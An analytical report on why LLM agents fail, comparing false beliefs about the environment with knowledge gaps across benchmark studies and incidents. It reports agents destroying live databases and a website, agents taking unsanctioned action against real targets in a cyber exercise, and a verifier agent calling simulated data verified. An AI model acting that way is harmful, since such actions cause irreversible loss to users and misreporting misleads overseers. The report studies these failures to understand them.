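A real incident may have had a similar cause. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the system began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which gave the automation false information about what was live and what was safe to delete. A second attempt on that laptop would have started with the same false information.

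Suppose an agent fails once, and an investigator then considers three explanations equally likely: an occasional slip that happens 30% of the time, a knowledge gap, and a misleading environment. The agent then fails two more times.

| Explanation | Chance of two more failures | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.09 / 2.09 ≈ 4% |
| Knowledge gap | 1 | 1 / 2.09 ≈ 48% |
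| Misleading environment | 1 | 1 / 2.09 ≈ 48% |

The repeats have nearly ruled out a slip, but they haven't shown whether the agent had a false belief about its environment or lacked a fact about the world. To find out, the investigator could change the environment's signals without supplying the fact, for example by making the failed change of directory print an error. If the failures stop, the missing signal probably caused them.

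Knowledge gaps don't always cause repeated failure either, because an agent can guess correctly or discover the rule by checking the result. Xu and colleagues tested services that numbered the months from either 0 or 1 without documenting which. Agents with no experience of the service always succeeded when January was 1, the usual convention, and succeeded 40% of the time when January was 0. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, an agent would fail three times in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.216).

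Slips can recur if the attempts are not independent. Some harnesses make the model always choose the most probable next token, so repeated runs may be almost identical. A useful repeat needs some randomness in the model's choices and an environment restored to its original state, with no notes or files left over from the failed attempt.

### The agent that misread "sudo: not found"

The agent that built a shared folder in the wrong place, after reading `sudo: not found` as a lack of permission, is a hard case because the evidence was in its context from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues' record of the run shows that the agent used a Gemini model. Its second command very probably created `/srv/shared`, but it decided that it could not create folders there and tried `/tmp`. It again ran a `sudo` command after creating the folder, got the same message, and concluded that it could not create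 folders in `/tmp` either. Ordinary Linux users can normally create folders in `/tmp`, so the apparent failure there should have made the agent doubt its explanation.

The agent finally built the folder in its home directory, `/root`. That directory normally belongs to the administrator account, so the agent almost certainly had full rights and did not need `sudo`. It could have checked this with `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, and a directory listing would have shown that `/srv/shared` existed.

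We can tell without rerunning the task that state help would probably have worked, because an agent that learns it is the administrator and that the folder exists has little reason to build it elsewhere. The general fact would probably have worked too, since an agent that reads "not found" as "this program is not installed" can leave out `sudo`. The case therefore belongs in the "either one" row of the table.

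The best way to decide between the two is to check what the model knew. `sudo: not found` is a common message with a well-known meaning, and a Gemini model of that generation could very likely have explained it in a separate session. If so, the agent knew what the message meant but did not apply that knowledge, and the run is better described as a state error than as a knowledge gap. If the model had explained the message wrongly there too, knowledge gap would be the better description.

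The agent made the same mistake several times within the run, but these were not independent attempts, because its first wrong conclusion stayed in the context and influenced how it read later messages. Fresh runs with the same model would show how often it draws that conclusion. Runs with other models would help show whether the missing program tends to mislead agents in general.

### The production database

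In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal web project. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* quotes the developer as writing that they decided to try Claude Code and it wiped the entire database within ten minutes. The quoted lines don't include the cause.

Antipov, who also covered the junction incident, gives a more technical account based on the developer's post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair problems on its own. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through recorded changes called migrations. Prisma can work out what structure the migrations produce by replaying them in a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it empties first.

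The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from outdated migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. A few minutes later the agent stopped, told the developer that the database was gone and took the blame. The developer was able to recover or rebuild most of the content.

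According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused the live environment with a test environment, which would be a state error. One summary in the AI Incident Database likewise describes the command as intended for a disposable test database. But the command doesn't show what the agent believed. The agent may have known that the address belonged to the live database but not that Prisma empties a shadow database. That would be an easy mistake, because `diff` usually refers to a comparison that changes nothing. The agent could also have known both facts and failed to connect them.

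The four questions show what further evidence would help:

- **Evidence.** The trajectory might show the agent referring to the address as the live database shortly before the command. That would count strongly against the headline's explanation. A comment that it was about to use a test database would support it.
- **State.** In a safe copy of the project, the investigator could tell the agent which database the address belongs to. If it still ran the command, confusion between the databases would be an unlikely cause.
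- **General fact.** The investigator could instead tell the agent that Prisma empties any shadow database. This might prevent the loss either way, because an agent that had mixed up the databases might check the address after such a warning. Asking the model in a separate session what Prisma does to a shadow database would be more informative.
- **Repetition.** If the agent made the same mistake in nearly every run, a slip would be unlikely. The investigator would still have to rule out misleading labels in the project, such as a live address stored under a name that suggested a test database.

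The published evidence makes a knowledge gap at least as plausible as the mix-up in the headline. The developer had connected the agent to the live database specifically to work on it, and Antipov mentions no separate test database that the agent could have confused with the live one. The agent's apology doesn't show which mistake it made, because the agent wrote it after seeing the damage and could have written it in either case.

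### A false belief that does not cause the act

An agent can hold a false belief and do something harmful without the belief causing the harm. For example, an agent that attacks a real computer system may believe that the system is part of a simulation, but it might have attacked anyway. To test whether the belief caused the attack, researchers can correct the belief and run the task again.

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security challenge. Even if those agents believed their targets were part of the exercise, that belief would explain the attacks only if agents that knew the target was real attacked less often.

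## How often each kind of error occurs

In the most detailed published count, missing knowledge accounted for 24.0% of coding-agent failures and false beliefs about the environment for at most 42.9%. Other studies can't be used to check this ratio because they have no category for missing knowledge. In those studies, the categories closest to false beliefs about the environment account for 6% to 46% of failures, depending on the tasks and how each study defines the category.

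### 1,184 failed runs on the command line

The count comes from Zhao and colleagues at University College London, who studied runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks that agents carry out on the command line of an isolated machine. A program scores each run only on the machine's final state. The researchers combined seven models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2) with three harnesses, making 21 systems. They kept 89 tasks that allowed a comparison across all 21. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed.

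Two people, working from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, identified the decisive error in each failed run and gave it a single cause.

| Cause of the decisive error | What the agent did | Share of failures | State error or knowledge gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% | State error if the assumption was about the environment |
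| Neglected specification | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% | Neither |
| Misread output | Misinterpreted a command's output or an error message | 4.4% | Usually a state error |
| Ignored signal | Carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% | Usually a state error |
| Premature action | Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% | Often a state error |
| Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the domain, a tool or an API | 24.0% | Knowledge gap |
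| Capability limitation | Chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% | Neither |
| Environment blocker | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% | Neither |
| Other | | 0.6% | Unclear |

Zhao and colleagues classify the causes from false premise to premature action as "epistemic" and attribute 57.9% of failures to them. That figure overstates the share of state errors because it includes neglected specifications, in which an agent forgets a stated requirement. Such an agent is wrong about the task but may be right about the environment. Excluding these cases leaves 42.9%, which is still an upper limit because some false premises also concern the task, such as the assumption that any output format will do.

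The published table does not show how many false premises concern the environment, but we can work out how many would have to. Misread output, ignored signals and premature action add up to 12.2%. If all of these are state errors, then state errors outnumber knowledge gaps as long as more than about 38% of false premises concern the environment:

12.2 + 0.385 × 30.7 ≈ 24.0

That seems likely for command-line work, where so much depends on which files, programs and permissions exist, but the study doesn't establish it.

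The figure for knowledge gaps is also uncertain. It may be too low, because Zhao and colleagues may have classified some errors as false premises when the agent lacked knowledge that a manual could have supplied. The `sudo: not found` run is a borderline case.

The choice of tasks also affects the share of knowledge gaps more than you would expect from the large number of runs. All 21 systems attempted the same 89 tasks, so a single task that needs an obscure fact none of the models learned can produce 21 failures. The roughly 284 runs with knowledge gaps could in principle come from as few as 14 tasks, and a different set of 89 tasks might give a very different share.

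The harness also affects the share of failures caused by epistemic errors. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the same tasks, this share was 57% in OpenHands, 64% in MiniSWE and 80% in Terminus2. Each combination of model and harness had only about 56 failures on average, so some of this spread is chance. Across all 21 systems, the share ranged from 44% to 80%.

These figures are shares of failed runs and don't measure how often agents make each error. About a third of the runs succeeded, so knowledge gaps were decisive in about 16% of all runs and state errors in at most 28%. Agents also made errors that did not decide the outcome. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, and the cause table does not count these errors.

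### When the errors happen and when they show

In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The medians were step 12 for the point of no return, around step 16 for the first visible sign of error (excluding runs that never showed one) and step 27 for the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues use "point of no return" to mean only that the agent did not recover afterward, so a better agent might still have saved the run.

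Within a single run, the median time between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, so the gap between steps 7 and 12 makes recovery look easier than it was. In about 39% of runs, the agent had no step in which to recover, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. In the run where a change of directory silently failed, the first visible sign of the error came unusually late.

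The medians cover all causes together, but another part of the study compares how visible the different errors were. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them failures, and judge whether each run was already past saving. The table gives the share of such cases that it caught:

| Type of error | Knowing only the task's name | Knowing the task's requirements |
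|---|---|---|
| Environment errors | 38% | 42% |
| False premises | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gaps | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirements | 3% | 22% |

False premises and capability gaps were about equally hard to spot. The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

An agent with a false belief often has evidence against it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University examined how often this happens in failed runs and how the agents respond. They analysed 95 failures by multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that the agents had to answer by searching the web, reading files or running code.

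In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. The agents treated it as follows:

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

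In one run, an agent whose job was to verify the answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

The sample makes agents look worse than they are because it contains only failures. If an agent notices contradicting evidence and corrects itself, the run may well succeed and so be left out of the sample. The London study avoids this problem by including successful runs, in which agents responded to signs of error far more often than in failed ones.

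The labels also deserve caution. A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, and no human annotators checked its labels. Claude had the information that each run had failed, which makes contradicting evidence easier to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues partly checked its choices by comparing them with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. In 59% of these, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the human choice. When the difference was larger, Claude had usually chosen an earlier step, such as the point where a wrong assumption entered the plan.

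Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, 26% with an invented fact or result, and 11% with a misread or dropped observation, which is the closest match to a state error. Some of the inventions belong with the misread or dropped observations. For instance, an agent might give a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path, and the tool would report success. Claude had no label for missing knowledge, so a failure caused by lacking a fact would normally count as an invention or a wrong decision.

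### Other classifications

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting state errors directly. It covers 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 in five kinds of simulated work: airline bookings, retail orders, file management, customer records and medical records. In a "state awareness failure", one of its categories, the agent loses track of where it is in the environment, usually which folder it is in. This category accounted for 23% of GPT-4.1's failures in file management. It did not occur in the model's other four kinds of work, so it made up only 6% of the model's 53 failures.

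The true share of state errors is probably higher. In the medical tasks, GPT-4.1 failed ten times because it did not gather all the relevant records. The tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agent often did not notice that records were missing. Song and colleagues call this a navigation failure, but an agent that mistakes a partial history for a complete one has a false belief about what it has seen. Counting all navigation failures as state errors raises the share from 6% to 30%.

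Song and colleagues then changed the tools to give clearer information. When the tools reported the current folder after every move, GPT-4.1's state awareness failures fell from three to one. When the medical tool reported how many records remained, the ten navigation failures disappeared. Both results support the diagnosis, but four medical runs now failed because they exceeded the text limit. A run that ends with one error might otherwise have failed later for another reason, which a count of first errors does not show.

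*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) labelled the first unrecoverable error in 170 failed runs, which included customer service, diagnosing faults in Microsoft's cloud services, and open-ended web research. Three annotators agreed closely on a sample of 30 runs (κ = 0.89). The most common error was misinterpreting a tool's output, which caused about 31% of failures overall and between 20.5% and 34.1% in each group of tasks. This category is broader than state errors because it also includes mistakes such as miscounting the T-shirts in a product list.

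Lack of information from the user caused a third of the customer-service failures that Barke and colleagues studied, but none of the web-research failures. Such failures resemble gaps in private knowledge, but the agent usually lacked a detail of the request rather than a lasting fact about the world.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) classifies errors by what they contradict. Of 400 failed customer-service runs, 46.3% had a decisive error that contradicted something earlier in the record, such as a tool's output, and 52.4% had one that contradicted the task. In 86 failed programming runs, the figures were 24.1% and 73.4%. Errors that contradict the record include state errors, such as paying with a gift card after seeing that its balance is too low, but also arithmetic mistakes.

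*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed about 10,000 runs and divided the failures into action–plan, monitoring and outcome-evaluation failures. It links each type to skills the agent lacks, including state tracking. Its summary does not list factual knowledge among these skills. State errors would probably fall mostly under monitoring, but an agent's false belief that it has finished could count as an outcome-evaluation failure.

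The table sets the figures side by side. Only the London study gives a figure for knowledge gaps.

| Study | Failed runs | Closest match to a state error | Share | Knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 on the command line | Epistemic errors other than neglected specifications | At most 42.9% | 24.0% |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 95, mostly answering questions | Misread or dropped observations | 11%, plus some of the 26% that were inventions | No category |
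| Song and colleagues | 53 by GPT-4.1 in five kinds of work | Lost track of position, with or without navigation failures | 6% to 30% | No category |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 in mixed tasks | Misinterpreted tool output | About 31% | No category |
| Qi and colleagues | 400 in customer service | Conflict with earlier observations | 46.3% | No category |
| Qi and colleagues | 86 in programming | Conflict with earlier observations | 24.1% | No category |

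It would be a mistake to average these figures, because each study counts something different.

### Why the shares differ

Researchers can give the same error different names. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps on that basis. This is a clear state error, but they classify it as "invention of new information" because nothing in the record supported the belief. *OSReward (2026)*, a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, classifies overlooking an error message as a "perception error" and failing to update earlier information as a "memory error". It classifies ignorance of how the software works as a "reasoning-and-planning error", along with faulty logic and repetitive loops. Its totals therefore split state errors between two categories and combine knowledge gaps with other errors.

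The rule for choosing evidence can also cause knowledge gaps to go unrecorded. Qi and colleagues required annotators to identify explicit evidence that each error contradicted, such as an instruction or an earlier observation. For example, an agent may not know that a library function rounds its results. If nothing in the record mentions the rounding, the agent's decision contradicts nothing it has seen. If the program fails a test, the annotators can record a conflict with the task, but not the missing fact that caused it. Even with this rule, annotators often disagreed about what an error contradicted. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time for customer service and 52% for programming.

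A failed run usually contains several errors, so the measured frequencies also depend on which error the researchers count. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 381 errors, or more than seven per run. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Researchers could attribute this failure to the agent's bad decision to rename its account or to its false belief that it had asked the right person, which kept it waiting.

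The tasks limit which errors can occur. Customer-service tests usually put the company's rules in the agent's instructions. In one of the airline runs that Qi and colleagues examined, the agent offered to upgrade a single flight, although its instructions said that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. An agent at a real airline might never have seen that rule, in which case the same offer would come from a knowledge gap.

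Agents have more opportunity to fail from missing knowledge on Terminal-Bench. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which supplied most of the runs in the London study, compared five models across 340 categories of programming and command-line work. All five could handle 66 categories, mostly routine jobs such as converting data files, but none could handle another 65, which included formal verification, advanced scientific computing and outdated software. A benchmark with more such tasks would probably reveal more knowledge gaps.

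Researchers also differ in which failures they leave out. The London study could have had 5,040 runs, one for each system and task, but 1,197 of them (24%) crashed or never finished. Li, Yao and colleagues started with 7,936 runs and removed a third because they had timed out, had incomplete records or had run in a faulty environment. Song and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the agent reached its limit of 20 turns or 20,000 tokens, and such runs made up 12 of GPT-4.1's 53 failures. Leaving out unfinished runs may hide state errors, because an agent with a false belief can repeat itself until its time runs out. It may also hide agents that were searching for a fact they lacked.

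Including crashed runs can also distort the counts, because annotators may blame an agent for a failure caused by the crash. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that, in a public collection of failures, 26 of the 58 runs by one system had ended when a content filter blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of the 25.

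Most of the counts describe models from 2024 and 2025. Zhao and colleagues began collecting runs in May 2025, and Barke and colleagues used GPT-4o for their customer-service runs. Qi and colleagues' programming runs are the most recent, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but there are only 86 runs. The share of each kind of error may have changed since, because newer models know more facts and may also track their environments better.

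### From benchmarks to open-ended work

Benchmarks probably produce fewer stale beliefs than ordinary work does. On an isolated test machine, colleagues and other programs don't change files or delete folders while the agent is working, unless the designers arrange it. In 92 of the 95 runs Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, no agent changed any system it shared with other people. An agent that works for weeks in a company's live systems has far more chances to miss a change.

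Gaps in private knowledge are also likely to be rarer in benchmarks. A fair test has to be solvable with the information provided, so its designers try to include everything the agent needs. Ordinary requests may leave some of it out, and a gap of this kind led an agent to delete a user's unfinished worktree. Since benchmarks seem to undercount both kinds of error, they are a poor guide to which is more common outside them.

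Failures reported by practitioners differ from those described in research, but both are selective. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures described in research papers with those reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Failures in carrying out actions made up 65.5% of the GitHub reports but only 17.4% of the failures in the papers, which put more emphasis on reasoning and learning. People use GitHub to report faults that a programmer might fix, so a broken tool call is more likely to appear there than a false belief. The combined share of action failures, 53.5%, is a poor guide to agents in general because about three-quarters of the records came from GitHub.

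Users' complaints may also undercount agents' failures to adapt to changed circumstances. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' accounts of delegating work to agents, includes 863 cases (13.0%) in which an agent violated explicit instructions, but only 35 (0.5%) in which an agent failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Users can easily tell when an agent ignores an instruction they wrote, but to see that it missed a change, they would have to know about the change and connect it to the result. Some of these failures may therefore be reported as other kinds of error, and users may never have noticed others.

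A better estimate would need a random sample of ordinary tasks, including tasks users believed had gone well. Annotators would have to inspect the environment afterwards and ask about private facts that were not recorded. They would also need separate labels for false beliefs about the environment and missing knowledge, and a way to record both in the same run.

Even then, the more frequent kind of error might not be the more harmful one. These studies count each failed run once, regardless of the damage, so the junction incident would count the same as a website built in the wrong folder. An agent on a test machine can also do little lasting harm.

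## What greater capability does to each kind of error

More capable models make fewer state errors per step, largely because they reason in writing before they answer. They also know more public facts, but greater capability alone doesn't give them private facts or rules that apply in only one place.

### Losing track of the current folder

The most direct comparison of state errors in weaker and stronger models is very small. In the file-management tasks that Song and colleagues studied, losing track of the current folder caused 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures, 23% of GPT-4.1's, and 10% of those by o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

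These percentages are shares of failures, and they are based on very few runs. GPT-4.1's 23% is 3 of 13 failed runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. Song and colleagues don't publish counts for the other two models. They analysed 30 file-management tasks, so if o3's 10% refers to those tasks, it represents three runs at most.

A model's share of state errors also depends on how often it fails in other ways. In file management, 89% of o3's failures came from not following the user's specific instructions, which left 11% for all other categories. If o3 had lost track of its folder exactly as often as GPT-4.1 but ignored more instructions, its share of state errors would still have been lower than GPT-4.1's. A better test would count state errors per step on a task where little else can go wrong.

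### A test that supplies the plan and the facts

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total that starts at zero. If the first turn gives `apple`, which stands for 12, and the second gives `chair`, which stands for −30, the correct totals are 12 and then −18. The model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which words to look up and add), so it only has to carry out the plan.

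Like an agent in ListWorld, a model adding up a running total has to keep a changing value correct by working through its own history. A wrong total is not quite a false belief about an environment, though, because the total exists only in the conversation. When the parts of the task were tested separately, models were almost perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers, but slowly got worse when they had to add each new number to their own previous total. This suggests that the difficulty lies in keeping the total correct over many steps.

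Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without written reasoning, giving them one word per turn. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, though each family had only three or four sizes. Extra factual knowledge can't explain the larger models' advantage, since the prompt contained every fact they needed. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

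The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. They then checked whether the model updated the previous total correctly at turn 100, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, while smaller ones had declined. As the share of wrong answers rose, the large models became less accurate too. They call this effect self-conditioning. Training teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake may seem likely.

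Written reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the mistakes did no harm. Taking a majority vote over many answers generated without reasoning helped only slightly.

Reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. The table shows the largest number of words at which each model was right at least 80% of the time.

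| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | 6 at most |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | Over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

### What later studies add

These models date from 2025. Studies from 2026 use different tasks, so their results can't be used to update the table, but some test whether earlier mistakes still mislead stronger models.

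Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. These are simple averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
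| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The two strongest models lost little accuracy, although several of Gemini 3 Pro's published figures are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's and may include a copying error. The open models lost far more, even though all of them reasoned in writing. This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3's running totals, but the tasks differ. A model can compute a running total from the words and the dictionary without looking at its old answers, whereas a wrong solution to the same problem gives it an argument to follow. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most benchmarks.

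A model can carry an exact state through a long series of tool calls. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B compute an MD5 checksum in 196 dependent calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four large numbers from one call to the next. It produced the right checksum in 21 of the 34 runs it finished. Another 71 runs looped, stopped early or were abandoned during development, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 62% to 20%.

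Success collapsed when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context. Putting the same text into the model's ordinary replies did not help, so the model may need its reasoning to be where it appeared during training. An agent's ability to track state can therefore depend on its harness as well as its model.

Much newer models still get worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models that write code for simulated 3D worlds. In one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI. These sequences also test planning and knowledge of mechanics, so the drop may not come from state errors.

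### Why written reasoning helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. A transformer can process many parts of the text at once, but it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before producing the token.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on consecutive operations for Google's Gemma 3 models. At the longest inputs, the limit is 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662, only 2.6 times as high, for the model with 27 billion. Each operation is very small, such as adding two numbers, so a single change of state may take many of them.

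How much this matters depends on the kind of change. A transformer can in principle add a list of any length in one pass, because each layer can combine many numbers at once. It can also determine whether a lock has been toggled an odd number of times. Tracking five cups while someone keeps shuffling them is harder, because the effect of each shuffle depends on the order the cups were in before it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains that, under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups in one pass for shuffle sequences of every length.

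Written reasoning gets around the limit because the model makes another pass through its layers for each token, reading what it has already written. With the cups, the model can write down their order after each shuffle and then apply the next shuffle to that order. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that transformers that can write intermediate steps are strictly more powerful than those that can't. In the experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), which included a version of the cup problem, written steps helped most when the model had few layers.

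Real models may fall far short of what a transformer can do in theory. A transformer can in principle keep a running total without written steps, yet DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers that way. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with two-by-two tables to be multiplied in order, even the largest models without reasoning could not multiply two. Reasoning may therefore help mostly by making learnable tasks easier. The file-lock experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi fits this, since reasoning helped there even though a transformer can in principle count toggles in one pass.

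An agent can also avoid the computation by looking at the environment. After a hundred changes to a folder, it can list the folder's contents instead of working through every change.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent makes a state error in a fraction e of its steps, independently each time, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then

(1 − e)ᵗ

An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 0.1%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Improving single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of steps an agent can complete half the time from about 69 to about 693, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns," by Sinha and colleagues, takes its title from this mismatch.

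The formula can also estimate the error rate per call from the overall success rate. GPT-OSS-120B had a 62% success rate over 196 calls, which implies an error in about 0.25% of calls if all its failures came from independent, uncorrected errors.

Real agents notice and repair some of their errors. If the agent repairs a fraction r of them before they do lasting harm, only e(1 − r) of its steps contain a damaging error, and the chance of success becomes

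(1 − e(1 − r))ᵗ

| Steps with an error | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of its errors helps an agent as much as making a tenth as many. An agent that does both can complete tasks about a hundred times as long as an agent that does neither.

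The agent also has to repair the error in time. Suppose that at each step after an error, it has a 20% chance of repairing the damage and a 5% chance of making it permanent. It will repair 20 / (20 + 5) = 80% of its errors, and a 100-step task with a 1% chance of error at each step will succeed about 82% of the time. If the damage is permanent immediately, as when a script deletes the only copy of a file, skill at noticing errors afterwards doesn't help.

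A repaired error may still do harm if it stays in the context. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors, but its error rate per step rises from 1% to 3% once its context contains an error, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 85%, compared with 90% if the rate stays at 1%. Self-conditioning matters most for agents that can repair their errors, because an agent that can't will fail at its first error, before self-conditioning can affect later steps.

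Models don't always repair even simple errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process hundreds of records without written reasoning and number each one. The model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs it kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A model can therefore have a very low error rate and almost no ability to recover from errors, and a test in which it makes none won't reveal this.

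The risk from knowledge gaps grows with the number of facts a task requires rather than the number of steps, because an agent needs to learn a rule only once, while a state can change at every step. If a task depends on m separate facts and the agent has a chance k of knowing or finding each one, its chance of having them all is kᵐ. With five facts at 98% each, this is about 90%. If the task also takes 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of an uncorrected state error, the chance of avoiding such errors is also about 90%, so the overall chance of success is roughly 82%. If the task becomes ten times longer but requires no new facts, the chance of having all the facts stays at 90%, but the chance of avoiding uncorrected state errors falls to 37%.

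### Which knowledge gaps shrink

Newer models know more public facts. On AA-Omniscience, accuracy rose from 39% for GPT-5 in 2025 to 68% for Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, even though the later edition was harder. An agent that can search should find out still more, just as complete documentation helped agents new to a service in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

More training and search affect the four kinds of gap differently:

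| Missing fact | Effect of a newer, more capable model | Effect of search |
|---|---|---|
| Public, but the model did not learn it | The gap shrinks | It shrinks further, if the agent realises it should search |
| Newer than the model's training | Old gaps close, and new ones open after the new cutoff | It shrinks once somebody has published the fact |
| Private, or true in one place only | Little direct effect | Public search rarely helps, but internal documents may |
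| Unknown to everyone | No direct effect | No direct effect |

The ALFWorld results from Wang and colleagues illustrate the third row. Without help, GPT-5.4 did little better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it gained more from receiving the game's rules. Its greater general ability did not include knowledge of how this game's fridge works, but may have helped it use the fridge rule once it was given.

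Greater capability can help indirectly with the last two rows, because a stronger agent is better at discovering a rule by experiment. The table shows the share of episodes that older and newer models completed in Toh and colleagues' test with meaningless tool names.

| Model | Ordinary names | Meaningless names | Meaningless names that change | All difficulties together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
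| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% |

The last column adds random timeouts, and some tasks in it also have tight time limits. With ordinary names, all four models did well, since the names showed what the tools were for. The newer models also did well without that information, but they needed many more actions to find what worked. Claude Sonnet 5 needed more than four times as many actions per completed episode as with ordinary names. In a laboratory or a live company system, each extra action may take time or carry a risk, so an agent that can discover a rule may still be at a large disadvantage compared with one that already knows it.

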